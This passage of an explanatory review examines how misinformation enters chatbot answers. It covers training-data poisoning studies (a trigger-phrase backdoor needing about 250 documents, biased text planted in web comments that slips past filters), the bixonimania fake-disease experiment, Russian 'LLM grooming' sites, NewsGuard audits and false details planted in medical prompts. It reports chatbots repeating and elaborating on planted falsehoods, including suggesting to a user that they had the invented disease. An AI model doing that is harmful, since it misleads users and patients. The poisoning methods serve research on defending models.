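Alber and colleagues proposed checking each passage that a model writes. A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triplets, each consisting of two concepts and the relation between them. Theirs holds 416,302 triplets about 21,706 medical concepts, which its makers extracted from PubMed. The check works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and turns each medical claim into a triplet.
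2. A smaller language model matches the triplet to the nearest wording in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma".
3. Software looks up the matched triplet. The claim passes if the graph contains it and fails if not.
4. For a negative claim, the software reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for it.

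The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its *recall*), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its *precision*). The F1 score in Alber and colleagues' abstract combines the two:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857.

The precision would be lower in practice. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, and the three figures are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful. Out of 1,000 such passages, about 715 would be harmful, and the check would catch 657 of them. It would also flag 161 of the 285 harmless ones, more than half. If a model instead wrote 70 harmful passages in every 1,000, the same error rates would lead the check to flag about 64 harmful passages and 525 harmless ones, so only about one warning in nine would be correct.

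A true claim fails the check if the graph doesn't include it. When the team switched to a standard medical vocabulary that records few relations between concepts, precision dropped to 72.1%. The check also doesn't show whether the model repeated a false claim from its training data or made it up, because it compares claims only with known facts.

### Does the number of false documents matter, or their share?

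If an attack requires a fixed share of the training text to be false, larger training sets offer some protection, because the same number of false pages makes up less of the total. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found no such protection against one kind of attack. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack didn't work with 100 of these documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

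The review *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* concludes from such studies that the success of an attack on medical AI depends on the number of false samples rather than their share of the training data. This conclusion is too broad when the attack inserts false facts. Ordinary text doesn't contradict a made-up trigger phrase, but a larger training set also contains more accurate pages about subjects such as vaccines, and those pages contradict the false claims.

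Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing misinformation in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how much more often the models preferred the favoured company. They held the share of biased text fixed, but each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of biased text can be calculated from the model's size.

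| Parameters | Share of biased text | Amount of biased text | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 tokens | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 tokens | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 tokens | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 tokens | 11.2 points |

In the top two rows, similar amounts of biased text had similar effects, although the share differed tenfold. In the bottom two, the lower share had a weaker effect. So the amount seems to matter a great deal, and the share may matter somewhat. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the training of existing models on false statements and found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, often in a sudden jump. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect, which is that facts confirmed by thousands of pages are harder to shift than preferences between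 companies.

### What filters and later training remove

Developers filter web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues simulated whether biased text inserted into the comment sections of web pages would get through. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that inserted comments could reach the training data through 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same training collection.

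The filters had let through 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. This is expected, since the filters judge length, language and writing quality but don't check facts. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the misleading claims. These estimates come from one openly documented set of filters, and large companies may use stricter ones.

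Later training can remove more of the bias. When Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using clean examples, the rise in preference at the highest dose fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. Smaller models kept more of the bias. Alber and colleagues, however, found that harmful output was not significantly reduced by a prompt asking for evidence-based answers, by retrieved PubMed abstracts, or by further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Their models had never been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt was just more text to continue. Released chatbots are usually far larger and have had much more of this later training, including safety training.

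Some damage can remain even after later training restores the right answer. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on data in which false capitals had replaced the true ones, then retrained them on the true capitals. The retrained models preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time when asked directly, but got only 10.8% of the games right, slightly worse than picking a city at random. Models that had never learned the false capitals got 88.4% right after the same retraining. Models that had seen the false statements alongside the true ones, which is closer to how misinformation appears on the web, got 82.7% right after retraining.

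## A fake disease that chatbots described as real

In March 2024 a fake eye disease called bixonimania appeared on the web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had invented it with her team to see whether chatbots would describe it as real. Unlike Alber and colleagues, who trained their own models on false medical articles, her team only put a few pages online and then questioned chatbots that large companies had built. Nobody had used the word "bixonimania" before, so a chatbot that brings it up unprompted must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the team's pages.

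### Two blog posts and two preprints

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea while teaching medical and psychology students where language models get their data. She knew that developers train models on Common Crawl, she told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected text from an academic to carry more weight than text from a company. She also mentioned the disease in blogs.

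According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two posts on Medium and two preprints. One post, "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", dates from March 16. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that recognises the disease from photographs of pink eyelids with 92% accuracy. Preprints.org received it on April 15 from the nonexistent Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, approved it on April 25 and put it online the next day. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on May 6, two days after submission. It describes a trial in which four weeks of blue light, for up to twelve hours a day, increased the pigment around people's eyes by 15%.

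The team filled both preprints with jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". In the first preprint, the team call their accuracy impressive "as this entire paper is made up", and thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. In the second, they report recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and assign some of them skin types Q to Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints acknowledge funding from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation and give blue light a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

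Osmanovic Thunström also tried to limit the harm. ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026) reports that she consulted an ethics adviser and chose a mild condition. She meant the name to warn doctors, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

### The answers of April 2024

Chatbots were describing the disease as real by mid-April 2024, according to ThePrint. Journalists have quoted or described only a few answers from that month, but much of the content in those answers can be traced to the preprints.

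| Chatbot | Answer | In the preprints? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Bixonimania is an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" | Both call it rare | Repetition |
| Gemini (Google) | Excessive exposure to blue light causes it | Yes, though the first preprint's abstract claims only a "potential link" | Repetition |
| Gemini | See an ophthalmologist | No | Added advice, not a false claim |
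| Perplexity (an AI search engine) | One person in 90,000 has it | Yes, in the first preprint's abstract | Repetition |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Your symptoms might be bixonimania | The disease is there, but not the user | Elaboration |

The team invented the figure that Perplexity gave, though it looks like the kind of precise detail a model makes up. It is the best evidence that a chatbot was drawing on the planted text, because a model is very unlikely to produce 90,000 by chance. Copilot's answer is much weaker evidence. A chatbot could call almost any unfamiliar disease rare and intriguing just by elaborating on the user's false premise. If Copilot did that, the planted pages did not influence its answer.

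ChatGPT went beyond the planted text in a different way, by making a new false claim about a person when it told them that their symptoms might mean they had bixonimania. This could lead someone with an eye infection to put off treatment if they also believed the first preprint, which says that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. None of the quoted answers repeats those statements.

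None of the answers looks like a fabrication. But some of these labels could change in light of the blog posts, which may have contained details that the preprints lack. For example, news reports list soreness and itching among the symptoms, but neither preprint mentions them.

The chatbots may never have received most of the glaring red flags that ThePrint describes them as ignoring. Search systems often give a model only an extract from a page, and the first preprint's abstract, the only part with the prevalence figure, contains none of the jokes about Starfleet or made-up patients. The quoted answers don't show whether the chatbots received the whole preprint or only the abstract, and calling the disease real would be a more serious failure if they had received the whole preprint.

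### Why search is the likelier source

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around training data, but the chatbots' answers in April 2024 almost certainly came from search. The first dated blog post appeared only about four weeks before mid-April, and developers need much longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it.

The earliest answers can't have come from the preprints, because neither was online in mid-April. A chatbot that described the disease then must have drawn on a blog post. If Perplexity gave its figure that early, the figure also came from a blog post, perhaps the one about how many people suffer from the disease. If it gave the figure in the last days of April, the abstract is the more likely source. Although the second preprint also calls the condition "intriguing", Copilot can't have taken the word from it, because that preprint didn't go online until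 May.

Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that she had expected the disease to get too few mentions for models to pick up. That would be reasonable for training, where a handful of pages is a tiny share of billions. Even the attack that Souly and colleagues tested needed far more documents. But a search for an invented name returns exactly those few pages, because the name is a data void.

The chatbots sometimes brought up bixonimania even when the user had not named it. Osmanovic Thunström began by describing pink eyelids, and the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and had described long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. A chatbot that searched for those details together could easily have found the team's pages.

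### From a preprint to a medical journal

On November 27, 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). The study covered 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes, which dermatologists call periorbital melanosis (POM). Patients with severe POM averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild POM. Soon after discussing screens as a cause, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They cited the second preprint, whose full title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

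Most of that sentence repeats the preprint, but Banchhor and colleagues added that research on the mechanism was "underway", while the preprint only calls for such research. People, like models, can elaborate on a falsehood, although Banchhor and colleagues may have used a chatbot. Nobody has established how they came across the reference. The preprint describes a pink tint, but the skin of the 250 patients ranged from brown to bluish grey.

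The reference would have passed the title checks that catch invented references, because the preprint existed under the title that Banchhor and colleagues gave, and its link worked. An editor would have had to open the document to find the problem, as with the fake journals on Zenodo.

Cureus retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publication and only after Nature asked about it. In *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, Tangermann quotes the retraction notice, which gives the reason as "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Nature published its report on April 7. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep as fabricated. It had been online for nearly two years.

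### The answers of 2026

Osmanovic Thunström thinks the Cureus paper by Banchhor and colleagues made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, because a peer-reviewed journal had now mentioned it. She has no set of answers from before and after publication to test this. But a chatbot answer from March 2026, quoted in ThePrint, may show the paper's influence. It called bixonimania a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis". Neither preprint uses the word "melanosis", but Banchhor and colleagues use it throughout and call the disease a form of periorbital melanosis.

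The chatbot could have substituted one medical synonym for another on its own, so the match doesn't prove that it drew on the Cureus paper. If it did, the false claim had spread from the team's pages to a journal and then to a chatbot's answer. That would be most of a loop, but the first step would be missing because people, not a model, made up the disease.

By 2026 the models could also have learned about bixonimania in training, because developers had had almost two years to collect the pages, but the chatbots' answers don't show whether they did. That March, ChatGPT described bixonimania to Nature as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later it described the disease as real. The change probably came from different search results, a differently worded question or chance, unless OpenAI had switched models between the two answers. Other chatbots called the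 disease "not widely recognized", which still implies that some doctors recognise it.

Asking the same models with web search switched off would distinguish between the two explanations. If a model without search connected bixonimania with eyelids and blue light when asked only what it is, the model must have learned the connection in training. A model whose training data end before March 2024 would be a useful comparison, since it could only guess. Osmanovic Thunström doesn't describe running either test.

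After Nature's report, several chatbots began to answer correctly. OpenAI told the magazine that its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. That may be true, but the corrected answers are poor evidence for it, because a search for bixonimania now returns news stories about the hoax and a Wikipedia article. A fairer test of the newer models would use another invented disease that no journalist has written about.

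### What one traceable falsehood can establish

The experiment had no control condition. The team could have asked the same chatbots about a second invented disease that appeared on no web page. If Copilot had also called that one rare and intriguing, its answer about bixonimania would not be evidence that the planted text had influenced it. The lack of a control matters most for the questions that named the disease. Smithsonian magazine reports that other questions left out the name but described excess eyelid colouring due to blue light, which gave the chatbots both the main symptom and the supposed cause. Perplexity's prevalence figure is still evidence of the planted text's influence, because neither the name nor the symptoms would lead a model to that number.

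The published answers also can't show how often chatbots described the disease as real. There are only a handful, with no count of the questions asked to get them, and journalists have good reason to quote the most striking ones.

Another objection is that people accepted the disease too. Three authors cited it in a paper that passed the journal's review. Joke diseases have also entered medical publishing in other ways. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a supposed case report of a man whose heart was in his abdomen. Its author had copied it from a 2015 April Fools' paper and later admitted that the report was fake. That was fraud, whereas Banchhor and colleagues seem only to have failed to check a source. Both cases weaken any claim that only a chatbot would accept bixonimania as real, but neither offers another explanation for the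 chatbots' answers.

A benchmark such as *TruthfulQA* measures how often models give false answers but not where each answer came from. For bixonimania, the date of each preprint and most of its wording are known, which helps trace answers to their sources, though not measure how often models give false ones. Researchers can rule out a preprint as the source of an answer given before it went online, trace a prevalence figure to an abstract, and notice when a chatbot starts using a journal's vocabulary.

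PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* describes a later test that used more questions. In 2025, Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, invented a luxury paperweight manufacturer called Xarumei, spread conflicting stories about it across the web, and asked eight AI platforms 56 questions. Almost all of the platforms used false details from the stories, even though an official FAQ denied those details.

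This test is more informative than the jokes in the preprints because the denial was on a separate page that a search could find. However, Xarumei's official page was as fictional as the stories it contradicted, so neither account was true. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal argued that Ahrefs had missed the real significance of its findings. The results are better evidence that the platforms repeat planted text than that they favor false claims over true ones.

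## Russian propaganda sites and false news claims in chatbot answers

The Pravda network publishes far more than the few web pages that were enough to make chatbots describe an invented disease as real. Its roughly 150 websites carry pro-Kremlin stories, many of them false. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, and a few others focus on a theme. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and does no reporting of its own.

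In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the Pravda network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers. This tactic, called *LLM grooming*, involves publishing false claims in bulk so that developers will train models on them (a form of data poisoning) or so that chatbots will find them through search. Outsiders can't easily establish whether the people behind Pravda have this aim, because a site that automatically republishes everything would look much the same if its owners only wanted to impress their funders. Researchers can, however, measure how often chatbots repeat the network's claims.

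### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, has published most of the figures on this subject. In June 2024, its report *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) found that a third of the answers from ten chatbots repeated stories from fake local news sites set up by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. When NewsGuard tested claims from the Pravda network in March 2025, the figure was 33%.

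NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news more generally. Researchers typically pick ten claims and ask each chatbot about every claim in three ways. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) lists these as neutral, leading and malicious. One false claim from August 2025 was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A neutral prompt asks whether he did, a leading prompt might ask why he did, and a malicious prompt might request a news article about the insult. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the use of malicious prompts by arguing that foreign actors use chatbots to write propaganda.

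NewsGuard sorts the answers into those that debunk the claim, those that repeat it, and non-responses, in which the chatbot declines to answer. In June 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reported that 28.49% of answers from 11 chatbots repeated a false claim, 11.51% were non-responses and 60% were debunks. With 30 prompts per chatbot, that comes to 94, 38 and 198 answers out of 330. Some of NewsGuard's headlines give a "fail rate", which counts both repeated claims and non-responses as failures and was 40% that month.

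| Audit | Repeated a false claim | Non-response | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports the rise from 18% to 35%. By January 2026, the rate had fallen to a little over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard again tested the same 11 chatbots on ten claims in May, but its public summary doesn't give an overall rate.

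Each audit tests only ten claims, so one unusually difficult claim can move the overall fail rate by several points. The rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that this was because July had fewer fast-moving stories. In June, stories had developed faster than chatbots could find fact-checks for them. Some of the difference between any two months therefore comes from changes in the news rather than in the chatbots.

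Each chatbot's score is based on 30 answers. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in three answers (10%) and Inflection's Pi in 17 (57%). Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier, but this time it repeated false claims in 14 of its 30 answers, a change too large to be explained by chance.

### A study that found 5%

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

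The researchers used three kinds of prompt to test whether such citations came from successful grooming or from data voids. They reasoned that grooming would produce Pravda citations on all sorts of subjects, while data voids would produce them only where better sources were missing.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's March report | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
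| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The specific claims included details of supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. Most of NewsGuard's prompts were also about narrow claims, but not all of them led chatbots to cite Pravda. When asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", chatbots cited no sites in the network, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because they find few other sources.

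This is good evidence that the network hasn't swamped subjects that reliable media cover, but weaker evidence against grooming. A network that republishes everything would be cited only where it had no competition, so its citations would cluster in data voids whether or not its owners were trying to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics, which Pravda doesn't do. But bulk publishing is also an easy way to fill many voids without knowing in advance where they are. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, uses "grooming" to mean targeting data voids, so under that definition the two explanations don't conflict.

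The data-void explanation also accounts for the citations better than it accounts for the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers.

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots made things up, because they saw no invented web addresses and because several chatbots supported the same false claims, which would be unlikely if each had invented its answer independently. However, the questions contained those claims, so several chatbots could agree with the same false claim without drawing on the same page, or any page. Some of the 17 answers may therefore repeat the prompt, and others may repeat training data or sites outside the Pravda network, so none of them needs to be a fabrication.

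Most of the answers that cited Pravda were sceptical. Of the 30 that didn't use the link as support, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes the site seem more credible than it is.

### Why the estimates differ

Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. In NewsGuard's regular audits, a third of the prompts are neutral, a third imitate users who already believe the false claim (leading prompts), and a third imitate users who want help spreading it (malicious prompts). Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in response to 10% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malicious ones. Its overall score would be 35%, but someone who asked only neutral questions would get a false claim 10% of the time.

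Leading questions are harder even for chatbots that answer other news questions accurately. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test that asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6% correctly, but accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Malicious prompts, such as requests to write a false article, measure something different, because the chatbot may contain all the information needed to debunk the article and the person who asked isn't misled.

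The choice of claims also matters. Many reliable pages answer questions about ordinary BBC stories, whereas NewsGuard selects claims that somebody is actively spreading. Alyukov and colleagues included three claims that the media had already debunked, but those three prompts can't explain much of the gap. If all 21 false answers had come from the other ten prompts, the rate for those ten would still be under 7%. If they had all come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those five would be 13%.

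Differences in scoring and in which chatbots were tested may explain some of the remaining gap between the results. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard's March report of counting answers that mentioned a false claim but flagged it as disinformation, and of publishing neither its full prompts nor its coding rules. Their own study didn't test Pi or Perplexity, the two worst performers in NewsGuard's August audit. Gemini did about equally badly in both, with 13.5% in their study and 17% in NewsGuard's. ChatGPT's results are harder to explain. It supported a false claim in at most 3 of 104 answers in April 2025, but repeated one in 40% of NewsGuard's answers that August, though NewsGuard tested different claims and used a different range of prompts.

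A test from July 2026 avoids some of these problems. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Researchers asked each of six popular chatbots one neutral and one leading question about every narrative, and used no malicious prompts. To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the beginning, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers passed. The rest included muddled answers as well as complete failures, so the share that simply endorsed propaganda was smaller.

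NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines to compare them with the chatbots. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. Chatbots completely failed less often than search results did, but the AI summaries above the results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

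All of these results are for English, except for part of the BBC test. An earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). Those rates count non-responses as failures, but a scarcity of independent reporting in both languages is one plausible cause.

### One question in a data void

The question about Igor Grosu shows how a void can lead a chatbot to give a false answer. The claim in the question came from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that plants invented stories and spreads them through many outlets.

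1. Somebody publishes the invented remark, and other sites copy it. Reliable outlets have written plenty about Grosu, but none has reason to write that he did *not* call Moldovans sheep.
2. A user asks a chatbot whether he said it. The chatbot searches for something like "Grosu Moldovans flock of sheep".
3. The pages that match this search best are the ones that contain the phrase, and until a fact-check appears, those are the false ones. Accurate articles about Moldovan politics match less well because the phrase isn't in them.
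4. The model summarises what it has found and links to it. Several copies of one story can look like several independent sources.

Desmarais (2025) reports for Euronews that six chatbots repeated the claim and that several linked to Pravda sites. The models summarised the pages properly, but the error lay in the choice of pages. Lawfare describes the same process with other Storm-1516 stories, in which distinctive phrases recur across fringe sites until AI systems reinforce them.

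Chatbots are more likely to reject a false claim about a widely reported event. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR's testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise. The monastery is a UNESCO World Heritage Site, so a search would probably have turned up many accurate accounts of the attack.

According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, shows that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The sources may have caused the failures, but the test doesn't prove it, since a hard question could lead to both.

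Sometimes the false page also supplies a false source. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that impersonated *Le Point*, so Meta AI was repeating a false citation rather than inventing one. It said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

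### Answering from weak pages or not at all

A chatbot could avoid repeating the Grosu story by saying that it had found no reliable source. According to The Decoder, the rate at which chatbots declined to answer in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while developers gave more chatbots web access and made them more likely to answer.

Over the same year, false answers rose by 17 percentage points and debunks by 14. If the two sets of claims were about equally hard, these extra answers replaced 31 non-responses in every hundred. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does. A scoring rule much like the one Kalai and colleagues propose for factual tests would give one point for a debunk, none for a non-response and a penalty of *L* for repeating a false claim. Per hundred prompts, the chatbots of 2024 would score 51 − 18*L* and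 those of 2025 would score 65 − 35*L*. The 2024 chatbots score higher if *L* is greater than 14/17, or about 0.8, so anyone who thinks that repeating a false claim does at least as much harm as a debunk does good should prefer them.

But web access alone doesn't explain the change, because Perplexity was already a search product in 2024, when it had a perfect score. A refusal doesn't protect the user from the false claim either, because someone who gets no answer may turn to a search engine, and NPR found that search results failed more often than chatbots.

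A chatbot can also answer and warn that its sources are weak. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT explained that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. This tells the user more than a refusal would. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could mark queries that hit a data void and pass the warning to chatbots that use their results.

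### Does a fact-check fix the answer?

If chatbots give false answers because reliable pages are lacking, publishing a reliable page should improve the answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested this by asking chatbots about false claims before and after it published articles about them. Starting in February 2026, it asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions and recorded 39 major errors in five months.

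The fact-check seems to have worked best for a picture of a Ryanair cabin. A passenger had nearly been sucked out of a plane window, but the widely shared image of the damage was AI-generated. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* pointed out that the image didn't match real photographs. Every model that had been wrong about the picture answered correctly when Full Fact asked again.

Other answers still contained errors. Two Gemini models still gave wrong answers about AI-generated images of Earth after the fact-check was online. Grok had accepted a fake quotation, attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, that the UK had "lost its moral compass". When asked again later, it got the quotation right but added a new error.

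Something similar happened with a false story that Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. Gemini's answer denied the story but then included a false claim about King Charles. That claim may be a fabrication, or it may repeat a different hoax. Full Fact's *Prince William has not challenged Sadiq Khan over London’s priorities* mentions earlier fake stories about clashes between Khan and other members of the royal family. In either case, a page that corrects one claim doesn't prevent a different false claim in the same answer.

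Corrections this quick almost certainly reached the models through search, as Germain's hot-dog ranking did. Google and OpenAI objected to Full Fact testing the models through a programming interface. Developers who use such an interface can often choose whether the model searches the web, and a model that doesn't search can't find a new fact-check.

Chatbot answers also vary by chance. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini's verdict on the same prompt differed between runs 17% of the time. Full Fact's later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, put 22 questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. A single answer that changes after a fact-check might have changed anyway. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement the fact-checks caused by asking each question many times and including false claims that nobody had yet checked.

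Other research suggests that fact-checks help a great deal when a model has them in its context. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, at judging how true claims were. Reasoning added 0.06 on average, and ordinary web search helped some models more than others. Supplying the relevant fact-checks directly helped most. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which examined answers about that year's conflict in the Middle East, also suggests that fact-checks help Grok. But an article can't fill the void if a chatbot's search misses it, and the report urges fact-checkers to stop treating publication as their last step.

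Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may also greatly improve a model's answers once the fact-checks enter its training data. That would help on subjects where the same falsehoods circulate for years. No model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive civic questions in Full Fact's benchmark, which covered topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots' more common mistakes were giving out-of-date figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

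## False details placed in medical prompts

A chatbot can also get a false claim from the question itself. A doctor might paste in a patient's record that contains an error, or a patient might ask about a disease whose name they have misremembered. Medical cases work well for testing this because a researcher can write a realistic case, invent one detail and know which part is false.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 such cases, called vignettes, for *Multi-model assurance analysis* and had doctors check them. Each contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave the vignettes to six models in three ways: with default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and with a temperature of zero, which makes a model always pick the most likely next word.

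Without the cautionary prompt, the models accepted the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. Adding the prompt cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, at 53% without the prompt and 23% with it. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so random word choice doesn't explain the errors.

### Where repetition ends and elaboration begins

One of the invented conditions was Casper-Lew Syndrome. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025) quotes a chatbot's description of it but not the vignette. Suppose the vignette describes a man with a fever, a headache and a stiff neck, and lists Casper-Lew Syndrome in his medical history. The answer then divides like this:

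| Part of the answer | In the vignette? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The man has Casper-Lew Syndrome | Yes | Repetition |
| It is "a rare neurological condition" | No | Elaboration |
| Its symptoms include fever, neck stiffness and headaches | The symptoms are, but not as signs of the syndrome | Elaboration |

The model starts elaborating as soon as it explains what the name means. The last row is elaboration too, because the model added the link between the symptoms and the syndrome, although the symptoms themselves could all have come from the vignette. That link is the most dangerous part of the answer. Fever, headache and a stiff neck are classic signs of meningitis, and a doctor who thought a known syndrome explained them might stop looking for another cause.

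The chatbots also described Helkand Disease, another made-up condition, as a rare genetic disorder, even though nobody had planted pages about it. Copilot could therefore have called bixonimania rare without having read the pages planted about it.

The published rates don't separate the two types. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), the team counted an answer as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Omar says the chatbots "often expanded on" the misinformation but gives no percentage. The 66% is therefore an upper limit on how often the models elaborated.

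### GPT-5 and the cautionary prompt

The cautionary prompt told the model to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. By default, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, worse than GPT-4o's 53%. With the cautionary prompt, its rate fell to 7.67%, or 23 cases in 300 if the team used the same number of vignettes as before.

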